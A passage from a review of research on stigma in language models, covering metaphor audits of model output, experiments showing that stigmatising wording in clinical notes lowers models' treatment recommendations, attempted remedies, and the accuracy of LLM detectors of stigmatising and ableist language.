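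Eating disorders, bipolar disorder, alcohol dependence and schizophrenia received the most stigma tags in every model. Assumptions of danger appeared mainly for alcohol dependence and schizophrenia, while models more often presented the person with an eating disorder as incompetent. Sankar and colleagues suggest that the similar ranking across models may reflect shared biases in training data. The test material could also explain it, because every model was given the same single description of each condition, with only the person's background changed. The bipolar description, for instance, mentions sleeping more, avoiding colleagues and feeling flat, but no period of unusually high mood, so stigma towards the man it describes isn't necessarily stigma towards bipolar disorder.

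The descriptions themselves contain framing words. The man with psychosis "insists he feels well" and "denies hearing an actual voice", and the man with bipolar disorder "denies crying spells". If a model's reasoning expresses doubt about what these men say, the doubt may come from the prompt.

### The two categories that no model produced

None of the 49 examples expressed hopelessness or moral failing. This is surprising, because blaming people for their illness is one of the most common kinds of stigma in public surveys, and one of the 14 questions asks whether the person's "own bad character" might be the cause. Safety training may have taught models to avoid these statements because they are easy to recognise as prejudice.

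Sankar and colleagues do not claim the models are free of such beliefs, and 49 examples are too few to show it. By a common rule of thumb, finding none in 49 random cases is compatible with a true share of up to about 6 per cent. The main analysis then used only the other six categories, so the judge had no tag for hopelessness or moral failing if either appeared in the remaining text. The boundaries between categories also matter. Accepting a woman because her depression is treatable comes close to saying that someone with an incurable illness is a lost cause, but the researchers count it under treatment.

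One of the remaining categories may contain metaphors. "Burden" and "drain" are conventional metaphors that describe a person as a weight or a leak. The researchers tagged the idea however it was expressed, so someone could search the tagged text to count how often models used the metaphors and how often they stated the cost literally.

### Measuring reasoning by its length

Calvin Lai's team avoided the problem of judging words by measuring how much reasoning a model produces. In *When AI Hesitates*, Lai (2026) explains that people sort words more slowly when a task pairs groups and traits against the usual stereotype. Similarly, reasoning models produced more reasoning for information that goes against common stereotypes than for information that fits them.

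Measuring the length of a model's reasoning requires no list of terms and no judge, so it might detect an association that doesn't appear in the wording. But a long reasoning trace can have several causes. A model might write more because an unfamiliar pairing is harder to process, or because it reasons about whether the task is fair. Reading the traces would help to distinguish these causes. To study metaphor, researchers could ask models to sort words about migrants with words about water, then with words about gardens, and compare how much reasoning each pairing takes.

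Stereotypes can also appear in a model's choice of whom to write about. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues examined 36,000 clinical vignettes and found that reasoning models still reproduced racial and gender stereotypes about disease. A vignette worded respectfully throughout can still contribute to such a pattern, which becomes visible only across thousands of vignettes.

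### Metaphors in what models write

Few counts of metaphor in model output exist, and none concern stigma. Hu and colleagues also note that few studies examine how reasoning models inherit metaphor's influence from training data.

Chang, Qu and Li (2026) come closest to an audit in *Metaphors We Compute By*. They had one Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, complete sentences such as "Death is like …" for five concepts: time, death, success, family and freedom. Each prompt either asked for a metaphor associated with the United States, Japan, China, India or Brazil, or named no culture. They ran each combination 20 times, which gave 600 metaphors, all in English. A second model turned each metaphor into a list of numbers so that they could measure how similar the metaphors were.

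The model often repeated itself, despite an instruction in the prompt to avoid clichés and shallow stereotypes. For death in India, 17 of the 20 metaphors described a clay pot that breaks so that the air inside rejoins the sky, an image from Hindu philosophy. For death in China, most described a fallen leaf returning to its roots. It seems that a general instruction to be original may not displace a metaphor that is strongly tied to a subject. A request to write about migrants without clichés might likewise produce a wave metaphor, but this experiment didn't include migrants.

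Chang and colleagues also report a Western default, meaning that the metaphors written for no particular culture resembled the American ones most. The evidence is mixed across their 20 comparisons, which paired each concept with each of the four other countries. The default metaphors were significantly closer to the American ones in six comparisons and closer to the other country's in two, with no clear difference in the other 12. The strongest results were all for time and death. About one significant result would be expected by chance. "American default" would be a more accurate name, because the United States was the only country in the study that is usually called Western without argument.

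The distances may partly measure local details. A prompt that mentions India is more likely to produce stepwells and textiles than one that mentions no country, as happened with metaphors for success. Two metaphors could differ in such details but express the same view of death. The method would still be useful for studying stigma. A researcher could ask a model to complete "Immigration is like …" many times and see which source domains dominate, though a model may behave differently when asked for a metaphor than when it uses one unprompted.

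*Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025) found a similar narrowness in word counts from literary text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 often repeated words such as "hope", "light", "darkness" and "heart", while human writers used more varied images, such as "sky" and "gaze". Reasoning versions of the models repeated themselves less. The paper counted single words, so its counts may include literal uses of words such as "light".

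*Not all ANIMALs are equal* (2026) used a language model to identify the typical situations, or semantic frames, that metaphors bring to mind. In a side experiment, the researchers gave the model tweets that were unlikely to contain water metaphors and asked it to find some. It produced almost the same frames as it had from suitable text, and its supporting examples either contained no water metaphor or didn't appear in the tweets. The model therefore seems to have a stored account of water metaphors that doesn't depend on the text it is given. However, the prompt had mentioned water, so the result doesn't show what the model writes unprompted.

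The same behaviour could distort any count that relies on a language model to find the metaphors. Leto and colleagues warn that their program may amplify biases from its model's training data, so they drew their qualitative conclusions from the original texts instead of the model's interpretations.

Removing metaphors on request is also difficult, much more so than avoiding a particular word such as "addict". When Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri had models rewrite metaphorical sentences literally, the new sentences still contained metaphors, and people had to check them all. The researchers take this as a sign that models can't tell metaphorical from literal language. The difficulty may also come partly from ordinary English, since it is hard to write about prices without saying that they rise, or about time without saying that it runs out.

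Researchers already have the methods to count stigmatising metaphors in model output properly. They could ask current models for news reports, council letters and summaries about immigration, with no metaphors in the prompts, and score the results for the seven source domains that Mendelsohn and Budak used. They could then compare those scores with scores for texts people wrote from the same facts and for model answers to matching prompts about tourism. Scoring an open model before and after fine-tuning to reduce bias would show how many of the metaphors the fine-tuning removes. Researchers would need to count metaphors per 1,000 words, because the two versions may write answers of very different lengths.

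## Experiments that add stigmatising words to a clinical note

A language model can avoid demeaning words in its answers and still be influenced by those in its input. Hospitals are beginning to use language models to summarise records and suggest diagnoses, and many records already contain words such as "claims" and "noncompliant". To measure the effect, researchers write a neutral and a stigmatising note about the same invented patient and compare the treatments that readers choose. The stigmatising notes contain mostly framing words and labels, and hardly any metaphors.

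### How doctors in training respond

In an experiment published in 2018, researchers at a large American teaching hospital recruited 413 medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training). Each read one of two randomly assigned notes about a 28-year-old man who comes to the emergency department in severe pain from sickle cell disease. The notes differed in about 20 places. For example, the man "is not tolerating the oxygen mask" in one note and "refuses" it in the other. The researchers took the stigmatising phrases from real records at the same hospital.

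All participants answered seven questions about the patient, which produced an attitude score between 7 and 35. The average was 25.1 after the neutral note and 20.3 after the stigmatising one. The residents also chose his pain treatment, which the researchers scored from 2 to 7 for intensity. That score averaged 5.3 after the neutral note and 4.7 after the stigmatising one. When the researchers asked about the loaded phrases after participants had judged the patient, many could pick them out.

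Later studies support the effect on attitudes. Among 75 American trainees in rehabilitation medicine, those who read a stigmatising note scored 4.8 points lower on a similar scale. The evidence on treatment is weaker. *Effects of Stigmatizing Language on Trainees' Clinical Decision-Making in Substance Use Disorders* (Sheth, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) gave 366 medical students a case of opioid withdrawal. Those who read the stigmatising version chose less effective treatment, but the wording explained only about 1.3 per cent of the variation in their choices.

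Stigmatising words can also distract clinicians. Wesevich, Langan and colleagues (2024), in *Biased Language in Simulated Handoffs and Clinician Recall and Attitudes*, played 169 residents and students recordings in which one doctor briefs another about a patient. After a briefing that blamed the patient or a parent, 77 per cent correctly answered a question about the patient's care, compared with 93 per cent after a neutral one. Briefings that stereotyped or doubted the patient had no clear effect on memory. Each kind of bias was tested with different patients, so differences between the cases may partly explain why only blame had a clear effect.

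### The same test on nine models

*Artificial Intolerance* applied this design to language models. The Johns Hopkins team, which included two researchers from the 2018 experiment, tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5. The team wrote one neutral note for each of four conditions that often attract stigma: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, a disorder that causes widespread pain.

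The researchers prepared 21 stigmatising substitutions for each note, seven each expressing doubt, assigning blame and maligning the patient's character. They tested 1, 4 or 7 substitutions of a single type, and 1, 4, 7, 14 or 21 from all three types together. With the neutral note, that made 15 versions. They then varied the patient's name, age, gender and race to produce 128 variants of each version. In the sickle cell case the patient was always Black, so they varied the gender of the patient's partner instead. Each model therefore judged 1,920 notes per condition, or 69,120 in the whole experiment.

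The sickle cell case closely follows the one the doctors in training had read. A 48-year-old man who takes a strong opioid every day arrives with pain he rates at ten out of ten. In the neutral note, he recently moved and must wheel himself three blocks from the bus stop, so he had trouble getting to an appointment and could not collect his last refill of hydroxyurea, a drug that prevents pain crises. In the stigmatising note, he "no-showed" for the appointment and is "poorly compliant" with the drug. He has also been "cussing at nurse", and his girlfriend is lying on the bed with her shoes on.

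The model then chooses one of four treatments. The weakest is ketorolac, a non-opioid anti-inflammatory painkiller. The researchers treat the next two, 4 mg of morphine and 1 mg of hydromorphone, as equivalent. The strongest is 4 mg of hydromorphone. The researchers shuffled the options so that a model couldn't favour a position in the list. The table shows the options for all four conditions.

| Condition | 0 points | 50 points | 50 points | 100 points |
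|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sickle cell disease | Ketorolac | Morphine, 4 mg | Hydromorphone, 1 mg | Hydromorphone, 4 mg |
| Obesity, with knee pain | Continue current plan | MRI scan | Referral to a surgeon | Scan and referral |
| Cirrhosis | Stress adherence to treatment | Also admit to remove fluid | Also refer for transplant evaluation | Both additions |
| Fibromyalgia | Stress adherence to treatment | Also offer pregabalin | Also complete forms for workplace changes | Both additions |

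Suppose a model gives the strongest treatment to half of the 128 variants and a middle one to the rest, for an average score of 75. If stigmatising words lead it to choose a middle treatment every time, the score falls to 50, a change of −25. The score measures how much treatment the model offers, not whether the treatment is correct. A large opioid dose can be right for a man who takes opioids every day, but in both versions of the note he is drowsy and not wearing his oxygen mask, which some doctors would see as a reason for caution.

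### What the added words changed

All nine models tended to choose less intensive treatment when the notes contained stigmatising language. A single stigmatising sentence produced a statistically significant change, and the effect grew as the researchers added more. Language expressing doubt reduced treatment most, followed by blame and maligning, but the differences were modest. Qwen and DeepSeek changed their decisions most and GLM least, and some models hardly changed theirs for some conditions.

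Statistical significance is a poor measure of the effect's size here. The 128 variants describe the same case with a different patient name or age, so counting them as separate evidence makes even a small shift look convincing, as with Xu and Hu's repeated questions. The Johns Hopkins team's test for treatment also looked for any change in the mix of options, so it could count a switch from morphine to the equivalent dose of hydromorphone, which leaves the score unchanged. The effect grew steadily with the dose of stigmatising language, which is better evidence that the words lowered the scores.

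Treatment fell most for fibromyalgia and least for sickle cell disease. The researchers suggest this is because fibromyalgia has no objective marker, so a model has little else to rely on once a note casts doubt on the patient's account. That explanation is plausible, but one story per condition is too few to establish it. The options also differ between conditions, and a model may drop workplace forms more readily than pain relief.

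The wording of the note affected treatment and attitudes far more than the patient's name, age, gender, race or sexual orientation did. The researchers conclude that the main source of unfairness in medical AI is shifting from open prejudice to hidden bias in language. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because adding many loaded phrases changes a note much more than replacing a name does. It also treats wording and race as separate influences, but they may be connected in real records, since earlier word counts found more biased language in Black patients' notes. A model that ignores race could still treat Black patients worse if their notes contain more doubtful language about them.

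*Artificial Intolerance* also concludes that models "exacerbate" human biases, but no doctors took part, so the experiment can't show whether models are more easily influenced than people. Two other studies did include doctors, but they tested other changes in wording, not stigmatising language. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) reports that models changed their treatment advice more than clinicians did when only the patient's gender or the style of the text changed. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), GPT-4o judged whether a patient needed a visit with 95.3 per cent accuracy on ordinary text and 73.6 per cent on text in a colourful tone. Llama's average accuracy hardly differed, and the clinicians' largest drop was under eight percentage points. The study changed the tone of only some cases, so differences between the cases may explain part of these gaps.

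### What the attitude scores measure

The Johns Hopkins team also gave the models a ten-item questionnaire about the patient. Scores fell for every model in every condition, even where treatment hardly changed. Gemini's scores fell the most and Claude's the least. Blame lowered scores the most and doubt the least, although doubt affected treatment more than blame did.

The questions help to explain this, since they include how likely the patient is to "fail to comply with medical advice" and how likely the patient is to abuse drugs. Blaming phrases describe a patient who missed appointments, refused treatment or took too much oxycodone. A model that answers "likely" after reading these phrases may only be using the information in the note. A careful reader would also give a lower score, whatever they felt about the patient.

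Other items ask how much the model likes, respects and feels empathy for the patient. The researchers in the 2018 experiment left these three out when they asked participants about their own attitudes, because they thought the questions didn't suit a patient who existed only on paper. The answers are even harder to interpret when they come from a language model.

*Artificial Intolerance* concludes that stigmatising language damages a model's "underlying computational representation of the patient", but the researchers didn't examine any model's activations. Their claim rests on questionnaire answers alone. They could get stronger evidence by adapting Sun and colleagues' experiments on "black" and "white". They would take the model's representation of the patient from the neutral note, insert it while the model reads the stigmatising one, and check whether its treatment recommendations return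 to those it gave for the neutral note.

### When a doctor's doubt is informative

A doctor may write that a patient "claims" he can't stand because she saw him walk easily to the vending machine after he said so. A colleague who reads her note would be right to take her doubt into account, and a model could be right to do the same.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published cases. After a model saw an expert's reasoning, its own list of possible diagnoses included the correct one 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Reasoning from a clinician who had missed the diagnosis lowered that rate by 5.4 points. Some of the gain was probably copying, because the expert's list contained the answer, but a model that ignored clinicians would still lose useful information.

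The Johns Hopkins team tried to rule out this explanation by keeping the vital signs and laboratory results identical in both versions. They state that only the subjective framing changed, but some pairs also differ in their facts.

| Neutral note | Stigmatising note | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| "still has 10/10 pain" | "insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" | Nothing |
| Couldn't get his last refill | "poorly compliant" | One missed refill became a pattern |
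| "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" | "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" | He does it more often, and runs out |
| Knee movement "limited by discomfort" | "Poor effort" | The doctor's finding |
| "has remained abstinent from alcohol" | "claims to have remained abstinent" | A stated fact became an unconfirmed report |

The last pair matters because doctors usually consider a patient's drinking when they decide about a liver transplant. A model that becomes more cautious when a man only "claims" to be sober may be responding sensibly to uncertainty. The neutral version is also misleading if the doctor has only the man's word that he is sober. "Reports 18 months without alcohol" would have conveyed the same uncertainty as "claims" without suggesting that he is lying.

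The control therefore does not show that the whole effect is prejudice. Some of the missing facts should have made a fair reader more generous, and some of the added details might call for more care. In the cirrhosis case, the stigmatising note describes the man as "irritable" and "uncooperative" with a neurological examination, and both can be early signs that liver disease is affecting the brain.

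Analysing the phrases one at a time would help, and it is possible because the team tested notes with a single substitution and published the models' raw answers. If "insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" leads models to recommend less treatment by itself, a difference in facts can't explain the effect. Someone could still argue that the doctor's doubt is evidence. Vignettes can't settle that argument, because an invented patient has no true level of pain. Researchers would need real records to check whether patients whose notes contain doubting words are less ill than others with the same symptoms. If they are just as ill, a model should give the doubt no weight.

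A model may also give a doctor's opinion too much weight. *ROUNDS* (2026) presented models with the same wrong diagnosis, attributed either to a clinician or to a layperson. In one set of cases, average accuracy was 61.0 per cent when the diagnosis was attributed to a layperson and 34.1 per cent when it was attributed to a clinician. Medical models were particularly susceptible on another set. In a stigmatising note, the doctor doubts the patient's report of pain, so the same tendency could lead a model to favour the doctor's view. However, the study tested explicit diagnoses, which are much more direct than a word such as "claims".

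### More reasoning, or a neutral rewrite

The Johns Hopkins team tried two remedies, each on only four combinations of model and condition. For each condition, they chose the model whose treatment decisions had changed most: DeepSeek for sickle cell disease, Qwen for obesity, Gemini for cirrhosis and Llama for fibromyalgia. The results don't show how well the remedies would work for models whose decisions had changed less, such as GLM.

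As one remedy, the researchers set reasoning to the maximum, after turning it off or setting it to the minimum in the main experiment. This reduced the effect on treatment but didn't remove it. It helped less when the notes contained many stigmatising phrases, and in the cirrhosis case the benefit almost disappeared in the notes with the most phrases.

Lopez and colleagues also found that more reasoning had mixed effects when the input included a misleading diagnosis. GPT-5 without reasoning included the correct diagnosis 10.4 percentage points less often after misleading input, but with more reasoning the loss was 1.7 to 4.4 points. For Qwen3, the loss fell from 11.7 to 3.9 points. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro families, more reasoning made no consistent difference. Explicit signals that the clinician was uncertain worked better, restoring the lost accuracy in the three models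 tested. A hospital could similarly tell its model to treat remarks about a patient's honesty as the writer's opinion, but none of these studies tested this.

The other remedy had each model rewrite the stigmatising note in neutral language, then choose a treatment from its own rewrite. The instructions defined doubt, blame and maligning, and required the model to keep every clinically relevant fact and add nothing. This helped less than reasoning did, and neither remedy improved the attitude scores much.

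The researchers conclude that models struggle to recognise stigmatising language even though it influences them. *See Me, Believe Me* (Andrews, Ohannessian and Zheleva, 2024) lends this some support. Andrews and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to remove stigmatising and doubting words from real intensive care notes, but many of its replacements were on their own list of such words. One of the most common was "reports", which participants in the documentation study mentioned earlier had recommended as neutral. Some of the apparent failures may therefore be disagreements about what counts as neutral.

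Rewriting can also introduce mistakes. One note in Andrews and colleagues' study described an unemployed woman who lived alone. GPT-4o-mini wrote that she "lives independently" and left out her unemployment, which could matter to anyone planning her discharge.

The rewrites in *Artificial Intolerance* may also have fallen short because the stigmatising notes left out information. The phrase "he no-showed" omits that the patient had trouble getting there, and the instructions forbade the model to add anything. The model might turn "claims to have remained abstinent" into "reports that he has been abstinent", but it couldn't restore the original statement of fact without guessing. Even a perfect editor would therefore produce a note less favourable than the neutral one, and this lost information could explain some of the remaining gap in treatment.

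Researchers could separate the two causes by asking doctors to rewrite the stigmatising notes without seeing the neutral ones. If models made fairer decisions from the doctors' rewrites than from their own, poor editing would be at fault. If the decisions were equally affected, the missing facts would be the more likely cause. The team had each model edit its own input because they considered a separate editing model impractical in hospitals. A separate model might do better, and it may be more practical than the team thought in hospitals that already use one program to draft notes and another to suggest diagnoses.

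### Reacting to a word and writing it

In these experiments the researchers put the stigmatising words into the prompt, so the results show how models react to such words but don't measure how often models would write them unprompted. A model might always write "reports pain" and still offer less pain relief after reading "claims pain", while another might copy "claims" into every summary without changing its advice. Counts of stigmatising terms in models' reasoning come closer to measuring how often models write such words themselves, although the notes a model has read can influence those counts too.

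The distinction also limits what the experiments show about inheritance. *Artificial Intolerance* concludes that models inherit the bias from human text, but the team didn't change or examine any training data. Perhaps models learned from medical records that doctors give less pain relief to patients they doubt. They may equally have learned from ordinary English that "claims" signals disbelief, then applied that meaning to the case. If the second explanation is right, filtering biased medical notes out of the training text wouldn't remove the effect.

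Hospitals may soon face both problems at once, because AI tools already draft notes from recorded consultations. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, searched 66,297 sections of such notes for a list of stigmatising terms. They found at least one in 21.4 per cent of the AI drafts and in 24.0 per cent of the clinicians' final versions. Some of the terms may have come from the consultation itself, but clinicians added stigmatising terms more often than they removed them, so hospitals can't rely on their review to remove these terms before another model reads the note.

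## How reliably stigmatising metaphors can be detected

To find demeaning wording in a text, a tester can search for listed words, train a classifier on labelled examples, ask a language model to judge the text, or show it to people from the group it describes. Researchers have tested all four methods, but mostly on labels and framing words in medical notes or on prejudice in comments about disabled people. Studies of metaphor detection have often used texts that stigmatise nobody, such as film reviews. The main exception is Mendelsohn and Budak's metaphor score for tweets about immigration, which matched people's judgements well only when the metaphor was obvious.

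Most of these studies report some combination of precision and recall. Precision is the share of a detector's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of the stigmatising passages that it finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a detector finds every stigmatising passage but half the passages it flags are harmless, its F1 is 0.67. Some studies report a macro F1, which is the average of the F1 for stigmatising texts and the F1 for harmless ones.

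### Addiction terms in intensive care notes

Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to find stigmatising language about drug and alcohol use. They searched about two million notes from a Boston hospital for terms that the US National Institute on Drug Abuse advises against, and found 42,641 notes with at least one. After a partly manual review, they classed 38,552 of these as stigmatising and 4,089 as harmless, such as notes that mentioned a "junky" cough or a patient's remark that he felt "stinking drunk". They then added about 34,500 notes without any of the terms, for a total of 77,104. The most common stigmatising terms were labels such as "alcohol abuse", so the study tests the detection of labels, not metaphors.

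The table gives the macro F1 on notes that the researchers had kept out of training.

| Method | All test notes | Only notes with a listed term |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0.680 | 0.340 |
| Llama 3 with written guidance | 0.890 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3 after fine-tuning | 0.970 | 0.896 |

The fine-tuned model correctly classified 97.2 per cent of the test notes and 97.9 per cent of 4,144 notes from a second hospital system, in Wisconsin.

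The word list did surprisingly badly, considering that the researchers had used a word search to find the stigmatising notes. Repeating that search on the 77,104 notes would find all 38,552 stigmatising ones and wrongly flag only the 4,089 harmless ones that contain a listed word, an accuracy of 94.7 per cent. The program in the comparison split each note at the spaces and looked up one word at a time, so it probably missed phrases and words with a comma attached. The fine-tuned model is about two and a half percentage points more accurate than a well-made word search, mostly because it correctly classifies harmless uses of listed words.

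Because the labels relied on a list of terms, a note that called a patient manipulative without using a listed term would have counted as harmless. An addiction specialist reviewed 93 notes that the fine-tuned model had flagged as stigmatising but the labels counted as harmless, and judged 10 of them stigmatising. For the model with written guidance, the specialist judged 22 of 186 such notes stigmatising. So the models found some stigmatising wording that wasn't on the list, such as "drug-seeking behavior". The review concentrated on flagged notes, so it can't show how much unlisted stigma the models missed.

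### How much the settings matter

Results are much worse without fine-tuning. Xavier, Carrington and Lambert (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models*, gave 3,643 hospital notes to two Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Human annotators had judged 1,783 of the notes to be stigmatising, using a broad definition that covers doubt, blame and stereotypes. In the paper's paraphrased examples, saying that a patient "refused to cooperate again" is stigmatising, but saying that a patient "declined the procedure" is not.

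The researchers varied the model's size and its temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. They also ran each version with and without six labelled examples in the prompt. The table shows the results at the lowest temperature.

| Model and prompt | Stigmatising notes flagged | Harmless notes flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, with examples | 94.1% | 52.6% | 70.2% |
| 3B, with examples | 28.9% | 5.8% | 62.3% |
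| 8B, no examples | 15.2% | 1.7% | 57.6% |
| 3B, no examples | 2.0% | 0.3% | 51.9% |

Labelling every note harmless would give an accuracy of 51.1 per cent, so the smaller model without examples was almost useless. Adding examples raised the accuracy of both models, but largely because they flagged more notes of every kind. The larger model found nearly all the stigmatising notes but also flagged more than half the harmless ones. Temperature mattered less, though raising it increased the share of stigmatising notes found by the smaller model with examples from 29 to 38 per cent.

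Of the same 3,643 notes, the smaller model without examples flagged 41 and the larger model with examples flagged 2,656, so a hospital's picture of its own records would depend heavily on which it used. Many of the mistakes were in long notes about complicated illnesses, where the models misclassified neutral descriptions of fractures or diabetes as judgemental. A small reasoning model from DeepSeek did no better, reaching at most about 60 per cent accuracy on 300 notes.

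The gap between 70 and 97 per cent should not be attributed entirely to fine-tuning, because Xavier and colleagues looked for a wider range of stigma, much of it in framing words, while Sethi and colleagues looked mainly for terms on a list. Both studies used small models, and today's leading models would probably do better on either task. A tester would still need to check the exact model and prompt on labelled text before trusting the counts.

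### When stigmatising sentences are rare

In both studies, about half the test notes were stigmatising. Stigma is far rarer in real text, so a much larger share of a detector's flags would be wrong there.

Suppose 2 per cent of the sentences in a collection are stigmatising, and a detector correctly classifies 97 per cent of the stigmatising sentences and 97 per cent of the harmless ones. In 10,000 sentences, 200 are stigmatising, and the detector flags 194 of them. It also flags 3 per cent of the 9,800 harmless sentences, which adds 294 false alarms. Only about 40 per cent of its 488 flags are correct.

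The general rule uses b, the share of sentences that are stigmatising; h, the share of stigmatising sentences that the detector flags; and f, the share of harmless sentences that it flags.

correct share of flags = b × h ÷ (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

For the same detector, the result depends heavily on b.

| Sentences that are stigmatising | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 97% |
| 10% | 78% |
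| 2% | 40% |
| 0.72% | 19% |

The last row matches the full Wisconsin collection, where only 2,072 of 288,130 notes, or 0.72 per cent, counted as stigmatising. When Sethi and colleagues ran their fine-tuned model on the whole collection, its macro F1 fell from 0.978 to 0.759, although the model and the stigmatising notes were the same. That score implies that about 36 per cent of its flags were correct, which is better than the 19 per cent in the table because the model wrongly flagged only a little over 1 per cent of the harmless notes. The most accurate setting in the study by Xavier and colleagues would do far worse, with fewer than 4 in 100 flags correct if 2 per cent of notes were stigmatising.

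Even if only about 40 per cent of the sentences a detector flags are stigmatising, it can still be useful when a person checks them, because reading the 488 flagged sentences takes much less time than reading all 10,000. If the detector were used as an automatic filter, it would delete about three harmless sentences for every two stigmatising ones.

False alarms also hide improvements. If debiasing halves the share of stigmatising sentences from 2 to 1 per cent, the detector in the example flags 4.9 per cent of sentences before and 3.9 per cent after, which looks like a fall of only a fifth. A tester who knows the detector's error rates can correct for this:

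true share = (flagged share − f) ÷ (h − f)

For the model before debiasing, this gives (0.0488 − 0.03) ÷ (0.97 − 0.03), which is 0.02, the correct answer. The correction relies on the detector making mistakes at the same rate on both versions of the model. The rates may differ if debiasing removes the obvious metaphors and leaves the faint ones, which are harder to detect.

### Models compared with disabled people

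Error rates are reliable only if the labels used to calculate them are, and for many kinds of demeaning language, the people it describes are the best judges. Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, collected 200 social media comments, 175 of them ableist, meaning prejudiced against disabled people. They had 130 disabled people and several AI models from 2024 rate how toxic the comments were, on a scale up to 10. The study tested judgements of attitudes in comments, few of which depended on metaphor.

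Disabled people rated the ableist comments 7.1 for toxicity on average. Three classifiers of the kind websites use to moderate comments gave average ratings between 3.3 and 4.0. Four large language models came closer to disabled people's ratings, with averages between 5.3 and 6.9. The largest gaps were for comments that sounded friendly. One comment praised a blind person's fashion sense as amazing "even though you can't see". Disabled people rated it 8.4, and Google's Gemini rated it 2.6.

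The language models also overrated the ableism of a comment explaining that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur that still hurts them. Claude rated it 6.6 and Llama 6.0, but disabled people rated it 1.3. A moderation system built on such ratings could remove comments that object to slurs and keep condescending compliments.

Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Keywords*, found a likely reason. They had four small open models label sentences about autism as ableist or not, and compared the results with labels from autistic people. The models relied heavily on single words. They usually flagged a sentence with a slur, even if the writer was quoting someone to disagree with them. They also flagged "aspie", a word some autistic people use for themselves. But they accepted sentences that called autism a "deficit" or an "illness", even after the researchers had shown them 58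 examples in which people had labelled such language ableist. Telling a model to answer as someone who accepts autistic people, or as an autistic person, didn't help much either.

The models also had trouble with figurative language. One writer compared talking to non-autistic people with playing chess against a colour the writer couldn't see. Only Google's Gemma 2 recognised this as a harmless figure of speech. DeepSeek's model interpreted the sentence as comparing autism to invisibility. This is a single example from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about current systems. But the reference labels covered only sentences on which the autistic judges fully agreed, and the models would probably do worse on disputed sentences.

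### Why some readers preferred the AI's explanations

A more recent study, *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026), reports results more favourable to AI. It used seven short stories, each about a character with a different kind of disability. The researchers asked 110 disabled people to mark ableist phrases in a story about their own kind of disability, explain the problem and suggest a correction. The researchers merged these notes into one set for each story, and GPT-4o produced another. More than 100 other disabled people then judged both sets, believing that AI had written both.

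On average, participants agreed with the human and AI notes equally often, 72.3 per cent of the time. When asked to choose, 43.9 per cent preferred the AI's notes, 23.4 per cent preferred the human ones, and the rest had no preference. They found the AI's explanations clear and consistent, and valued the human ones for their emotional depth and basis in experience. Some disliked the AI's tone or thought it changed too much. One complained that it had removed a character's deafness from the story.

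This seems to contradict the earlier study by Phutane and colleagues, whose participants described AI explanations as generic, clinical and judgemental. But in that study each model gave only a short reason for a rating, with GPT-4's averaging 12 words, while Smith and colleagues asked GPT-4o for detailed explanations with corrections. The human-written notes in their study were also at a disadvantage because the researchers had merged several people's comments, with GPT-4o writing first drafts. Participants complained that these notes were wordy and that some corrections didn't fit the explanations, possibly because of the merging. Smith and colleagues' study therefore doesn't show that readers would prefer AI to one skilled disabled editor.

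It can't show how often GPT-4o raises false alarms either. The researchers kept generating each story until at least two of three disabled readers found ableism in it, so no story was free of it. Earlier instructions that used published guides to ableist language had made GPT-4o inconsistent and too critical.

The disabled participants also disagreed with one another. Their Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.18 for the story about reduced mobility to 0.40 for the one about intellectual and learning disabilities. In one story, a blind woman feels "a sense of accomplishment" as she makes coffee. A third of participants thought this ableist because it treats an ordinary task as a triumph. When a panel is divided, there is no single verdict for a detector to match, so a tester should report what share of the panel objected.

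### Words with no agreed answer

Some of this disagreement is about principle. Guidance on addiction recommends person-first wording, such as "person with a substance use disorder", because it puts the person before the condition. Many autistic people prefer identity-first wording, such as "autistic person", because they regard autism as part of who they are. In the study by Smith and colleagues, people criticised the phrase "a talented software engineer with autism" in their notes for this reason. A detector trained on addiction guidance might accept that phrase and flag the wording many autistic readers would choose. One deaf participant objected to imposing any single set of acceptable words on people.

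The choice between person-first and identity-first language can also affect the detector's instructions. In the doctoral dissertation *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, Rizvi (2025) tested models with both versions of the question. Rizvi also measured how consistently annotators labelled the same sentences on different occasions, and took the results as a sign of the task's difficulty. The surrounding text can settle some cases. One example sentence in the dissertation is hard to judge alone, but the sentences around it show that the writer is referring to the false claim that vaccines cause autism.

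Everyday metaphors are harder to judge. Phutane and colleagues mention "blind review process" as an example of ordinary language in which ableism can be rooted. The phrase describes a lack of knowledge as a lack of sight, but treats the reviewers' not knowing who wrote a paper as an advantage. "Blind to the facts" uses the same metaphor and treats blindness as ignorance or stupidity. Someone could reasonably object to both phrases, only to the second, or to neither. A word list that contained "blind" would flag both, along with every literal mention of a blind person. "Wheelchair-bound", which Smith and colleagues give as an example of subtle ableism, is easier for a list to catch. It describes a wheelchair as something that ties a person down, although the user gets around with it.

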